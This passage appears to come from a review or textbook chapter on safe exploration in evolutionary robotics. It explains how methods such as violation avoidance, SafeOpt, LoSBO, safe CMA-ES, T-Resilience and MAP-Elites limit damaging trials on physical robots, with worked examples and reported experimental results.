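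For irreplaceable robots, by contrast, a lethal controller does more harm than a slightly worse one. The laboratory can delete a slightly worse controller after one disappointing trial, but a lethal one destroys a robot. If 75 per cent of trials were lethal, as with the replications in Blavatska and Waclaw's model, a fleet of 30 capsules would fall to about two after two generations and would probably be gone after three. A laboratory that can repair or rebuild its robots is somewhere between the two models, depending on how quickly it can replace lost robots.

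## Predicting which offspring are unsafe before running them

A fleet of irreplaceable robots would last longer if the laboratory could recognise a lethal controller before uploading it. In screening, a program tries to do this by using the results of earlier trials on the robot to predict whether each new offspring is safe. Only offspring that pass get a trial. The program can discard the others and mutate again, or alter them until they pass.

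All such methods assume that similar genomes behave similarly. They differ mainly in how much they use of what earlier trials revealed.

### Rejecting offspring close to a failure

The simplest method is violation avoidance, which Kaji, Ikeda and Kita proposed in 2009. For each offspring, the program finds the most similar genome already tested. If that genome was unsafe, the program rejects the offspring and generates another. Kim and colleagues note that the method can be added to an existing evolutionary algorithm and works with binary or continuous genomes.

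Suppose the wheeled robot has had two trials that differed only in a₃, the weight that turns it away from walls on its right. It was safe at −0.8 and hit a wall at 0. The program runs an offspring only if its genome is closer to the safe one, so it would run an offspring at −0.5 and reject one at −0.3. The dividing line is at −0.4, halfway between the two trials, regardless of where the robot actually becomes unsafe. A researcher can make the program more cautious by increasing the calculated distance to safe genomes. Doubling it moves the line to about −0.53.

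Violation avoidance accepts an offspring if the nearest genome on record is safe, so it cannot reject any until the record contains an unsafe genome. Until the first accident, the algorithm therefore behaves exactly as it would without violation avoidance, and with a safety budget of zero the method gives no protection. A researcher could avoid this problem by adding some obviously dangerous genomes to the record without running them.

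The method also does not account for how safe each trial was. A controller that kept 20 centimetres from every wall counts the same as one that barely avoided a collision.

### The Lipschitz rule

A stronger filter uses that margin, together with a limit on how fast safety can change from one genome to another. If s(x) is the safety score of genome x, and d is the distance between two genomes, the limit is a number L such that

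|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′) for every pair x and x′

L is called the Lipschitz constant, and it can be thought of as the steepest slope anywhere on the safety landscape. If a tested controller xₛ scores at least l(xₛ), an offspring x cannot score less than l(xₛ) minus L times the distance. The offspring passes if, for at least one controller already judged safe,

l(xₛ) − L × d(xₛ, x) ≥ h

where h is the lowest safe score.

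For the wheeled robot, the safety score can be its smallest clearance from a wall during a trial, with h set at 5 centimetres. At a₃ = −0.8 the measured clearance is 20 centimetres, but the measurement could be off by 3, so the lower bound is 17. If the clearance shrinks at a constant rate as a₃ rises and reaches zero at a₃ = 0, it changes by 25 centimetres per unit of a₃, so any L of 25 or more is valid. The table compares a cautious L of 30 with an underestimate of 12.

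| a₃ of offspring | Distance from −0.8 | True clearance (cm) | Predicted minimum, L = 30 | Predicted minimum, L = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 12.5 | 8 (passes) | 13.4 (passes) |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 2 (rejected) | 11 (passes) |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −7 (rejected) | 7.4 (passes) |

With L = 12, the program calculates that one offspring will clear the wall by at least 7.4 centimetres, but that offspring hits it. With L = 30, it rejects that offspring but also rejects the one at −0.3, which is safe.

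Each safe trial lets the search go a little further. After a trial at −0.5, the lower bound there is 9.5, and with L = 30 the program can accept offspring up to −0.35. The steps get smaller as the margin shrinks. If the measurement error stays at 3 centimetres, the search stops near −0.32, although the robot is safe up to −0.2.

### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause built this rule into an algorithm called SafeOpt in 2015. It gets the lower bound from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried controller from the scores of the tried ones. Each prediction has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near past trials and grows with distance from them. The bounds are

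l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

where β sets how cautious they are.

SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, so it uses a statistical model to choose each trial instead of mutation and selection. Among the controllers that pass the Lipschitz rule, it considers those that might be the best and those whose trial might show that more controllers are safe. It then runs the one with the widest gap between its bounds. An evolutionary algorithm could use the same safety test to filter its offspring.

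The original SafeOpt treats a low fitness score as the only danger. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended it to any number of separate safety scores, each with its own predictions. They point out that a controller that corrects strongly can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot and exceed the limits on its commands. The extended method can also account for conditions that nobody chooses, such as the battery level, by adding them as inputs to its model. That might help with robots whose scores fall with use, if researchers can measure the cause.

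### A comparison on two landscapes

Kim and colleagues (2022) compared violation avoidance with four methods based on Gaussian processes, which they say nobody had done before. The four were SafeOpt, a variant called Safe-UCB that always runs the safe candidate with the highest upper bound, and a modified version of each. The modified versions don't use L and accept any controller whose own lower bound is at least h. The baseline was an evolutionary algorithm with no protection.

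Each genome had two numbers, and each run had 100 trials and either two or ten safe seeds. One landscape had a single peak, with the top 5 per cent of the search area safe. The other was the four-peak landscape already described, with 35 or 25 per cent of the area safe. Kim and colleagues ran each method 20 times per setting. The table summarises the main results for runs with ten seeds. On the four-peak landscape, those seeds were split between two of the lower peaks.

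| Landscape | Unlimited unsafe trials | No unsafe trials allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One peak | The modified methods scored higher than the originals but made more unsafe trials | Only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB reached the peak efficiently |
| Four peaks | Evolution, with or without violation avoidance, found the highest peak; SafeOpt and Safe-UCB barely improved on their seeds | Modified SafeOpt and modified Safe-UCB did best; violation avoidance did very badly |

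Across the settings, violation avoidance led to as many unsafe trials as the unprotected algorithm or slightly fewer. On the four-peak landscape with a zero budget, its runs ended early because the first unsafe trial came early, as expected from a filter that does nothing before the first accident.

More seeds made the evolutionary methods less safe, partly because they also increased the population size. For the statistical methods other than Safe-UCB, more seeds led to fewer unsafe trials because the model had more data to learn from.

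Kim and colleagues calculated L from the test function itself and gave it to SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, an advantage the methods would not have in a real laboratory. Even with the correct L, both methods got stuck at poor solutions on the four-peak landscape. The function's slope along either variable reaches about 170 at the edge of the search area but never exceeds about 20 between the peaks. Because a single L has to cover the steepest part, both methods were far more cautious than they needed to be around their seeds.

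Kim and colleagues conclude that evolutionary algorithms are not safe optimisers in general but could become safe with screening. Their results for violation avoidance give little support to the claim about screening, though a better filter might support it.

### Tests on a real quadrotor

The clearest hardware test is in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, who call it the first use of safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot. They tuned two numbers in the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. One sets how strongly the drone reacts to errors in its position, and the other sets how strongly it reacts to its speed. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre while overhead cameras tracked it.

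The search covered 10,000 combinations of the two numbers, including some that would certainly have crashed the drone. It started from a single stable but sluggish controller and used the modified SafeOpt, with β = 2. The first trials stayed close to the starting point, the next ones spread out to extend the safe region, and the last ones clustered around the best controller. None of the 30 trials scored below the safety threshold, and the final controller was smooth and fast. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with the combination whose performance was most uncertain, and that combination makes the drone unstable.

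Thirty trials without a failure are encouraging, but if the trials were independent, the risk per trial could still be as high as 9.5 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The safety threshold was also a performance score, because Berkenkamp and colleagues reasoned that an unstable drone would score badly over a long enough trial. That reasoning is sensible for this task but not for every kind of damage.

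In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the drone again, this time with separate safety constraints. They report safely tuning both linear and nonlinear controllers and applying what the program had learned at one flying speed to other speeds. Later uses of SafeOpt and related methods include legged locomotion and a Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026).

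### How shortcuts void the guarantee

SafeOpt has a mathematical guarantee that, with a probability chosen in advance, no trial in the run will be unsafe. The proof requires β to be large enough that the bounds hold for every controller and every trial at once. In practice, the theoretical β has often been so large that the search could not move beyond its seed controllers, so researchers have used a fixed value such as 2, 3 or 4 instead.

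With β = 2, a normally distributed score has about a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below its lower bound for one controller at one moment. If all 30 trials ran controllers whose lower bound was exactly at the threshold, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe trial would be about 50 per cent. Most trials have more margin than this, so the real risk is lower, but estimating how much lower would require further assumptions.

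Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured the effect on a simulated test function. They gave SafeOpt a valid L and ran it 10,000 times from random safe starting points:

| How they set β | Runs with at least one unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated from theory, with the correct norm | 0 |
| Calculated from theory, with a norm four times too small | 1,338 |

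The norm in the table measures how irregular the function is, relative to the kind of function the Gaussian process is set up to model. Calculating β requires an upper limit on the norm. When that limit was set too low, about 13 per cent of runs had an accident, although the calculation was supposed to keep the figure below 1 per cent.

This is a problem because, as Fiedler and colleagues argue, engineers currently can't derive a limit on the norm from what they would realistically know about a robot. Guessing very high doesn't help, because the bounds become so wide that the search stops. Researchers also can't adjust β by trial and error, because errors would mean accidents.

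Their own method, LoSBO, does without the norm. It accepts an offspring if

y(xₛ) − E − L × d(xₛ, x) ≥ h

where y(xₛ) is the score measured in the trial and E is the largest possible measurement error. If L and E are valid, every trial is safe with certainty, whatever the Gaussian process predicts. The model only decides which of the safe controllers to try next. The worked example above follows this rule, with E = 3. An engineer can at least reason about how fast clearance might change or how far a sensor might be off, which makes L and E easier to defend than a norm. But someone still has to know them before the first trial. LoSBO has had at least one application to vehicles, in tuning a car's steering controller, as *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* mentions.

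Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes a method that makes no assumptions about the safety function, but it only keeps the rate of unsafe trials below a chosen nonzero level. This would suit a laboratory with several cheap robots better than one with a single expensive robot.

### Estimating L during evolution

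In *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*, Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024) brought the Lipschitz rule back to evolution. CMA-ES is a widely used evolution strategy that adjusts how far offspring spread from the parent in each direction, so steps can be longer in some directions than in others.

The safe version adds the following steps:

1. It fits a Gaussian process to the safety scores from the last five generations and takes the steepest slope of the prediction as its estimate of L. It measures distance relative to the shape of the cloud, so a direction in which the cloud is narrow counts for more.
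2. Around each recent safe genome, it draws a ball whose radius is the safety margin divided by L.
3. If an offspring lands outside every ball, it moves the offspring in a straight line towards the centre of the nearest ball until it reaches the surface. With L = 30 in the wheeled robot's example, an offspring at a₃ = −0.1 would move to −0.4.
4. If some offspring in a generation turn out to be unsafe, it raises L. The estimate grows tenfold if all of them were unsafe and about threefold if half were, then gradually shrinks again over safe generations.

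The program also starts cautiously, placing the cloud at the best safe seed and shrinking it until about 90 per cent of offspring should need no correction.

Uchida and colleagues tested the method on four standard mathematical functions with 5 or 20 variables, using ten safe seeds and 50 runs per setting. In one set of tests, the worse-scoring half of the search area was unsafe. With 5 variables, more than 75 per cent of runs had no unsafe trials. With 20 variables, the method made some unsafe trials in the early generations on two functions, but none later. The model learned from at most 60 recent trials, which is very few for 20 dimensions. Violation avoidance was again little safer than plain CMA-ES.

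In a harder set of tests, the best solution lay at the edge of the safe region. Safe CMA-ES had a median of zero unsafe trials on every function, while the other methods kept running unsafe trials throughout. However, it generally needed more trials to reach the same score, and almost twice as many on one function with 20 variables.

Fiedler and colleagues object to this approach when no accident is acceptable, because the trials used to estimate L already have to be safe. The objection seems right for methods that must guarantee safety from the first trial. Safe CMA-ES doesn't guarantee this, and it corrects an underestimate of L only after an unsafe trial. But safe CMA-ES is a reasonable choice when the safety budget is small and nobody knows L, as is probably the case in most robotics laboratories.

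A 2026 successor handles genomes made of bits, like those in the model of irreplaceable capsules. Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space*, estimate L as the largest change in predicted safety from flipping one bit. They tested strings of 10, 25 and 50 bits, with 25 runs per setting, and stopped any run that reached 100 unsafe trials. When the best strings were close to unsafe ones, violation avoidance and a method that only ranked unsafe strings below safe ones generally reached that limit. The new method found the best safe string while largely avoiding unsafe trials.

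These tests were easy for the method, however, because safety depended only on the number of ones in part of the string. Every bit that mattered had the same effect, so the model could represent the safety function exactly. On the capsule model's rugged landscapes, where bits interact, a model of this kind could easily miss the one flip that destroys a capsule. The method also lowers its estimate of L whenever that estimate would rule out every new string. This keeps the search moving, but the program then takes a risk by trying strings that the estimate from its data would have ruled out.

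### Falls and collisions

The Lipschitz rule requires safety to change gradually, but many robot accidents are abrupt. In the pole model of a two-legged robot, suppose the safety score is the number of seconds the robot stays up in a one-minute trial. At any k above 9.8, it scores 60. At k = 9.7, starting from a lean of half a degree, it passes ten degrees after about 12 seconds, so the score drops by about 48 over a change of 0.1 in k, a slope of about 480.

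Trials between k = 11 and k = 13 would not reveal this drop. Every score would be 60, so the estimated slope would be zero and the program would accept any offspring. A fixed L of 480 would be cautious enough for the drop's average slope, but the slope right at the edge is steeper.

A better safety score can help. If the trial includes a small steady push, the pole settles at a lean proportional to 1/(k − 9.8). For a push of 0.05, the lean is 1.3 degrees at k = 12, 2.9 degrees at 10.8 and 14.3 degrees at 10. The lean grows as k drops, well before the robot falls, so a model could learn from it that k is getting too low. Contact is harder because a foot either clears a step or catches on it, though the height of its clearance would give some warning. Uchida and colleagues leave safety functions with sudden jumps to future work.

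Noise makes sudden changes harder to recognise. Both of their methods assume no noise, and LoSBO assumes that noise never exceeds E. Neither assumption fits a robot like QuadraTot, whose servos shut down in some trials and not in others. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) derives bounds that allow for occasional very large errors and for noise that varies between controllers. The paper applies the method to a Franka robot arm, but only in simulation.

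### Seeds and separate safe regions

Every method that uses the Lipschitz rule needs at least one controller, called a seed, that is safe on the real robot. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that simulation or an engineer's knowledge can often supply one, even if it performs poorly. Because of the reality gap, a seed from simulation would still need a careful first trial. One seed may also be too few to estimate the Lipschitz constant L. With a single seed, safe CMA-ES sets L to 100, which suited its test functions but has no meaning for a robot's clearance in centimetres or temperature in degrees.

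The seeds also limit what the search can find. A legged robot might be safe at a slow walk and at a fast trot but fall at every gait in between. Starting from the walk, SafeOpt can find the best walk but never the trot, because it would have to pass through gaits it cannot accept. Its guarantee of finding the best controller covers only the controllers it can reach safely from the seeds. When Kim and colleagues placed all the seeds on an isolated peak of their four-peak landscape, none of the six algorithms found the highest peak, not even the one without protection.

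*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a method that can search separate regions. It accepts a controller if the upper bound on its safety, rather than the lower bound, is high enough. This means it can accept untested controllers whose safety is uncertain, and some of them turn out to be unsafe. If researchers have a second seed in the other region, supplying it would be safer on hardware.

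### Too many weights

SafeOpt checks a grid of candidate controllers, and the grid grows very quickly with the number of variables. The drone's two variables, with 100 values each, gave 10,000 combinations. The wheeled robot's six variables would give 64 million with only 20 values each. Safe CMA-ES does not need a grid, but its tests used at most 20 variables.

The simulated humanoid's network had about 167,000 weights, and the Lipschitz rule becomes too restrictive for a genome of that size. If the rule allows a distance of 0.4, as in the wheeled robot's example, a mutation spread evenly over all the weights can change each one by only about 0.001. The evolution strategy in the humanoid study used noise of 0.02, which moves an offspring about 8.2, or 20 times the permitted distance. L must also cover the most sensitive direction in the network, which reduces the permitted distance further,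 even for mutations that would hardly affect the robot's behaviour.

Screening is therefore most useful for controllers with only a few adjustable numbers, such as the drone's two gains or the settings of a fixed gait. For a large network, researchers could keep the weights of a controller they already trust fixed and evolve a few numbers that adjust its behavior. The Lipschitz rule would then have few dimensions to cover, but the robot could learn only behaviors that can be reached by changing those numbers.

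## Searching in simulation before trying anything on the robot

Unlike screening, simulation works for controllers of any size. If an evolutionary run has 40,000 trials in simulation and ten on the robot, nearly all the bad trials happen in simulation, where they do no harm.

The remaining risk comes when a controller moves to the robot, because selection favours gaits whose performance the simulator overestimates. Suppose 1,000 gaits all really walk at 0.20 metres per second, and the simulator's speed estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The fastest gait in simulation will appear to walk at about 0.36 metres per second. This overestimate tends to grow as evolution tries more gaits.

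Much of the research on this problem uses damaged robots. The review article *Evolutionary Robotics* explains that a broken leg or motor widens the reality gap, the difference between a robot and its model, so a method that copes with a large gap may also help a robot recover from damage. A damaged robot is also a hard case for safe exploration, because nobody knows which of its old controllers are still safe.

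### Correcting the simulator

One approach is to use each real trial to improve the simulator. Bongard and Lipson (2004), in *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change*, did this for a four-legged robot with a method they called estimation-exploration:

1. Evolve a controller in the current simulator.
2. Run it on the robot and record the sensor readings.
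3. Evolve the simulator. Each candidate adds up to four changes, such as a missing leg, a weak motor, a jammed joint or a sloping floor. Selection keeps the candidates whose simulated sensor readings best match the real ones.
4. Go back to the first step with the best simulator.

An earlier version compared only how far the real and simulated robots walked. This worked badly for partial failures, because two robots with almost the same fault soon move quite differently. The new version compared averaged sensor readings from the first 20 of 1,000 time steps, before small differences had time to grow. In one run, an angle sensor had lost half its signal. After one trial, the program identified the right sensor but overestimated the fault and wrongly diagnosed a jammed joint as well. After two trials, it identified the fault exactly.

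In most cases, four trials on the damaged robot restored its performance. Evolving new controllers directly on a similar damaged robot took 3,550 trials and recovered only 80 per cent. The "physical" robot in both experiments was a second simulation, so the method had to find the damage but not cope with real friction or worn gears. For a comparison on real hardware, Bongard and Lipson cite Mahdavi and Bentley, whose robot needed 400 trials and nearly seven hours to recover 72 per cent of its function.

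The method also had trouble with faults that the simulator could not represent, which made up three of the 13 test situations. In one, a body part lost half its mass, but the program could make parts heavier but not lighter. In these cases, the method could only search for the closest incorrect explanation and then evolve a controller for a simulated robot that did not match the real one.

In 2006 Bongard, Zykov and Lipson applied the idea to a real four-legged robot shaped like a starfish. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) describe the method in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*. The program kept 16 candidate models of the robot's body. It chose, from 36 possible test movements, the one for which the models' predictions differed most, ran it on the robot and adjusted the models to fit the result. After 15 of these tests, it evolved a gait in the best model. The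 robot learned to walk again after losing a leg, but only half the runs found a correct model.

Testing the movement the models disagree about most is efficient, but it may not be safe. If half the models predict that the robot will stay level and half predict that it will tip over, the test is very informative, but by the program's estimate it also has an even chance of tipping the robot over. Small movements limit the harm. When Koos and colleagues tried a version of the method on a six-legged robot, each test moved only one leg, and the tests took less than four minutes in all. The danger came afterwards, when they ran the evolved gaits on the robot. None worked on the damaged robot, and even on the intact robot some made it fall over or walk backwards.

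### Predicting which gaits will transfer

Koos and colleagues left the simulator alone and tried to learn where it was wrong. They built on the transferability approach, which Koos, Mouret and Doncieux had published in 2012 and tested on a quadruped and a small wheeled robot. For a controller c, the error is

T(c) = |F_sim(c) − F_real(c)|

where F_sim and F_real are its performance in simulation and on the robot. In this case, performance was the distance walked in three seconds. After each real test, the program updates a statistical model that predicts T for untested gaits from the pattern of footfalls in simulation. Evolution then looks for gaits that go far in simulation and have a small predicted error, and it also rewards variety.

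Suppose a gait covers 80 centimetres in simulation but only 10 on a robot with a broken leg. Its error is 70 centimetres, and gaits with similar footfalls probably depend on the broken leg too. Another gait covers 45 centimetres in simulation and 42 on the robot. Its error is only 3 centimetres, so the program favours similar gaits without identifying the broken leg.

The resulting algorithm, T-Resilience, evolved 100 gaits for 1,000 generations and tested a randomly chosen one on the robot every 40 generations. Each run took about 19 minutes, including about six minutes for the 25 tests on the robot. Across five kinds of damage, the median gait covered between 30 and 65 centimetres in three seconds, while the robot's standard gait covered at most 26.

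When the robot had lost a hind leg, about half of those 25 tests tipped it over, because fast gaits evolved for an intact body are often unstable without that leg. The program ignored these falls when it updated its model, so it didn't learn to avoid them. It could easily have recorded each fall as a very large error instead. It could also have tested only gaits that its model predicted would transfer well, though it would then have learned less about the others. Koos and colleagues tried other ways of choosing tests in preliminary experiments and saw no significant improvement, but they were trying to find faster gaits rather than reduce falls.

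Comparing the robot with the simulator protected the search from faulty measurements. The robot estimated its speed with a camera, and an ordinary local search sometimes found gaits that made the camera system greatly overestimate the distance. T-Resilience avoided these gaits because the measured distance did not match the simulated one.

A small error still doesn't prove that a controller is safe. The fast walker with the overheating motor could cover exactly the distance the simulator predicted until the motor failed.

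### Searching a map of complete behaviours

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) did all their evolution before the robot was damaged. They used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm, which means it looks for many good solutions of different kinds instead of a single best one.

For a six-legged robot, they described each gait by the fraction of time each foot spent on the ground. Rounding each fraction to one of five values gives 5⁶, or 15,625, kinds of gait. The program started with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly picked a stored gait, mutated it and simulated the result. It stored the new gait if no earlier gait of the same kind was as fast. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits.

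When the robot is damaged, a second program searches this map. It starts by assuming that every gait will perform as it did in simulation, then corrects its predictions after each real trial. After a single trial, and ignoring noise, the correction is

predicted speed = simulated speed + similarity × (real − simulated speed of the tested gait)

Suppose gait A walks at 0.40 metres per second in simulation, gait B at 0.38 and gait C at 0.30. B has a similarity to A of 0.8, and C has a similarity of 0. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.05, a shortfall of 0.35. The prediction for B falls by 0.8 × 0.35, to 0.10, while the prediction for C stays at 0.30. The robot tries C next, and if C reaches 0.28, the search stops, because no other gait is predicted to be much faster.

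Cully and colleagues called the whole method Intelligent Trial and Error. On the real robot, it needed a median of three trials to find a fast gait when nothing was broken and eight after damage, which took about a minute. In 240 experiments, it reached its limit of 20 trials only twice. When one or two legs were damaged or missing, the gaits it found had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.05 or less for the standard gait.

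### Why the map reduces the risk

If evolution runs directly on the robot, each new genome gets its first trial there, and any mutation might break a working gait. With a map, all the mutations happen in simulation. Every gait that reaches the robot has already completed a full simulated trial and beaten the other gaits of its kind, though it may still perform badly on the robot.

Cully and colleagues measured how much this helps by removing parts of the method in turn. After 17 trials on a simulated robot with a missing leg, the full method had found gaits with a median speed of 0.26 metres per second. Picking gaits from the map at random gave 0.21. Two standard learning methods that adjusted the 36 gait parameters directly reached only 0.04 and 0.02, so they had found no working gait. Most of the benefit therefore came from the map rather than from how the method searched it. The researchers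 ran this comparison in simulation because on hardware it would have taken months and "repeatedly worn out or broken the robot".

The search also needs few trials on the robot, which matters as much as the quality of each trial. If 2 per cent of trials damage the robot, the chance of any damage is about 15 per cent over eight trials and 97 per cent over 180, the number in each early QuadraTot run.

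In a second experiment, on a robotic arm with eight joints, a standard search over joint angles often drove the arm into itself. One collision was unlikely to break anything, but hundreds could wear out the gearboxes, because each motor keeps pushing until it detects that it is stuck. Cully and colleagues therefore checked each pose from the standard search in a simulator before running it. They ran poses from their own map without this check, because MAP-Elites had already left out every pose in which the intact arm hit itself.

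Mailer, Nitschke and Raw (2021), in *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot*, repeated the method on another six-legged robot. Their simulator stopped a trial and gave it a score of zero if the legs collided or the body hit the ground. On the real robot, the search found gaits twice as fast as the standard gait when one or two legs were disabled. But it needed nine to 12 trials even when the robot was undamaged, probably because the simulated floor had too much grip and the real feet slipped on carpet.

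### When damage changes which behaviours are safe

These filters test whether a behavior would be safe on an intact robot. A joint stuck at an angle changes the shape of the whole arm, so a pose that avoided collisions before the damage may cause one afterwards. On a legged robot, some kinds of damage can make a previously stable gait flip the robot over. To handle this, Cully and colleagues gave a score of zero to impossible distance readings, which a flip could produce. Their search then avoided similar gaits, but it treated a flip as no worse than standing still.

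A filter built for the intact robot can also rule out behaviour that has become safe. In Mailer and colleagues' experiments, the gaits kept all six legs evenly spaced because legs that moved too close together had collided in simulation. After two neighbouring legs failed, the other four could have spread into the empty space to balance the weight, but the map contained few gaits that did so. Similarly, the robotic arm's map lacked the movements needed for two of the 14 kinds of damage, and the arm reached the target in only 60 per cent of runs with one and 80 per cent with the other.

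In *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016), Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues tried to make the search itself avoid harm. They were concerned about robots like the iCub, a child-sized humanoid that costs around 250,000 euros. They took their first estimates of safety from the simulator because they could not easily use SafeOpt, which needs starting points known to be safe, and these are hard to identify after unknown damage.

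Their method changes Intelligent Trial and Error in two places. MAP-Elites gets an extra dimension for safety, so the map stores gentle and rough versions of each kind of movement. For the iCub, which had to crawl, this dimension was the total force at its points of contact with the ground. Then, during recovery, the program predicts safety as well as speed. Both predictions start from the simulated values, and each trial corrects them. The program runs the behaviour x with the highest value of

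ECI(x) = EI(x) × P(c(x) ≥ 0)

EI(x) is the expected improvement, or how much faster x is likely to be than the best behaviour so far. The safety measure c(x) is zero or more when the forces stay within the limit, so P is the estimated probability that the trial is safe. If there are several safety limits, the program multiplies EI(x) by a probability for each.

Suppose one way of crawling has an expected improvement of 0.10 metres per second and a 20 per cent chance of being safe, and another has an expected improvement of 0.04 metres per second and a 90 per cent chance. Their scores are 0.020 and 0.036, so the program tries the second. But if the first had an expected improvement of 0.20, its score would be 0.040 and the program would choose it instead. The formula lowers the score of a risky way of crawling, but a large enough expected improvement can still outweigh the risk.

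Papaspyros and colleagues tested this method on a simulated iCub with four kinds of damage to its shoulder, elbow and hip joints. They compared it with the original method and with a version that treated speed and low force as two separate goals. They ran each algorithm 20 times on each of four maps of about 1,500 behaviours, with 30 trials per run. The last column of the table adds the assumption that one unsafe trial in 100 breaks the robot.

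| Method | Median unsafe trials out of 30 | Chance of a breakage |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Trial and Error | about 29 | 25% |
| Two separate goals | more than 22 | at least 20% |
| Safety-aware version | fewer than 10 for three kinds of damage, 14 for the other | under 10%, or 13% |

The safety-aware version also found the fastest safe crawling, although the difference was not significant for the kind of damage that caused 14 unsafe trials. This is the clearest measurement of unsafe trials in this line of research, and it shows a large improvement. But the figure of 29 out of 30 depends partly on the force limit, which the researchers chose after preliminary experiments on fast crawling. Even the best version may exceed that limit in up to a third of its trials, or nearly half in the hardest case, which is far too many for a robot that cannot tolerate any unsafe trials.

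Unsafe trials still occur because the first estimates describe an intact robot. If a map shows that a movement puts little force on a healthy hip, the program will predict the same for a locked one. Only a trial on the robot can correct that prediction, so each kind of movement that the damage has made dangerous can lead to at least one bad trial.

### Learning a model from safe trials

A robot can also build its own simulator from data that a safe controller collects. In the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition, entrants had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering in winds that changed from run to run. They could practise in a few winds beforehand, but the competition tested them in new ones. In *Neuroevolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Generalized Helicopter Control*, Koppejan and Whiteson (2009) describe their winning entry, a simple strategy that used no model, and several more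 complex approaches that learned one.

The model-based approach suits safe exploration. A cautious controller first flies the helicopter while the program records how it responds to each command. The program fits a model to these data, evolves a better controller inside the model and only then flies it. With a real helicopter, the many bad controllers that evolution produces along the way would run only in the model. The competition helicopters were themselves simulated, so a crash only lowered the score.

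A safe controller collects data only about safe flight, so a model fitted to those data can be inaccurate for other kinds of flight. Suppose the true air resistance on a helicopter is v² at speed v, and the cautious controller never exceeds a speed of 1. A model that predicts a resistance of v fits those data with an error of at most 0.25. If evolution then finds a controller that flies at 5, the model predicts a resistance of 5, while the true value is 25. Above the speeds in the data, the error grows as the controller flies faster. A designer can limit the search to speeds near those in the data, or widen the range a little after each flight.

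A version of this approach now works on a walking robot without a conventional simulator. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, learn a range of gaits from five hours of its own experience. They avoided a conventional simulator because it requires accurate modelling and reliable transfer to the robot, and they avoided evolution directly on hardware because it tends to need too many trials. Their method still aims for a collection of varied and good gaits, as in quality-diversity, but replaces mutation with reinforcement learning. While the robot collects data, a computer learns a model of its movements and trains the controller on runs predicted by that model.

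A person defines which states are safe, here those in which the robot is upright. The program adds a gait to its collection only if the gait comes from a safe state, and it trains the controller to keep the predicted penalty for unsafe states within a limit. The program must also learn to make that prediction, so the limit offers little protection in the first minutes, before the robot has data on what leads to a fall. The robot sends 20 commands a second and changes its target gait every 250 steps, so it makes about 1,440 attempts in five hours. After damage to its legs, the robot did better with its collection of gaits than with two other learning methods in three of five real tests, though with only two runs of each.

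### Hazards missing from the simulator

Simulators have improved a great deal since most of these experiments. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 survey of the move from simulation to real robots, finds that many projects have now made this move successfully in walking, navigation and handling objects, although problems remain. One of the main techniques is domain randomisation, which varies properties of the simulator, such as friction or motor strength, from trial to trial, so that a controller has to work across the whole range. Another technique adjusts the simulator to match data from the real robot, much as estimation-exploration did.

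Randomising the simulation can restore some of the safety margin that evolution removes. In the pole model of a two-legged robot, a controller with k = 12 stands in simulation but falls if the motors lose 20 per cent of their torque. If the simulator varies the torque by up to 20 per cent in either direction, any controller with k below 12.25 will fall in some simulated trials. Selection can then reject the controller with k = 12 before it reaches the robot.

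But randomisation varies only what the simulator already contains. Suppose the wheeled robot evolves in a simulated building without stairs. Its distance sensors point forwards, so they detect walls but not a drop. A controller's score doesn't depend on whether it would drive over an edge, and making the map of controllers larger or varying the friction does not change that. The danger would first show up when the physical robot was tested at the top of a staircase.

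Researchers can look for such cases deliberately. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) applies the idea behind MAP-Elites to the ground instead of the gait, to produce many kinds of difficult terrain. It notes that earlier work had similarly used quality-diversity to find failures when people and robotic arms work together. Such searches could expose a dangerous gait before it reaches the robot, as long as the simulator can represent the hazard, which a search over only slopes and steps can't do for a wet floor.

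Moving a controller to a second, more detailed simulator can also reveal problems without putting a robot at risk. *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026) examines whether signalling that evolved between robots in a flat world without physics still works with friction, collisions and inertia. A controller that fails such a test probably isn't ready for hardware, but one that passes may still depend on something that both simulators leave out.

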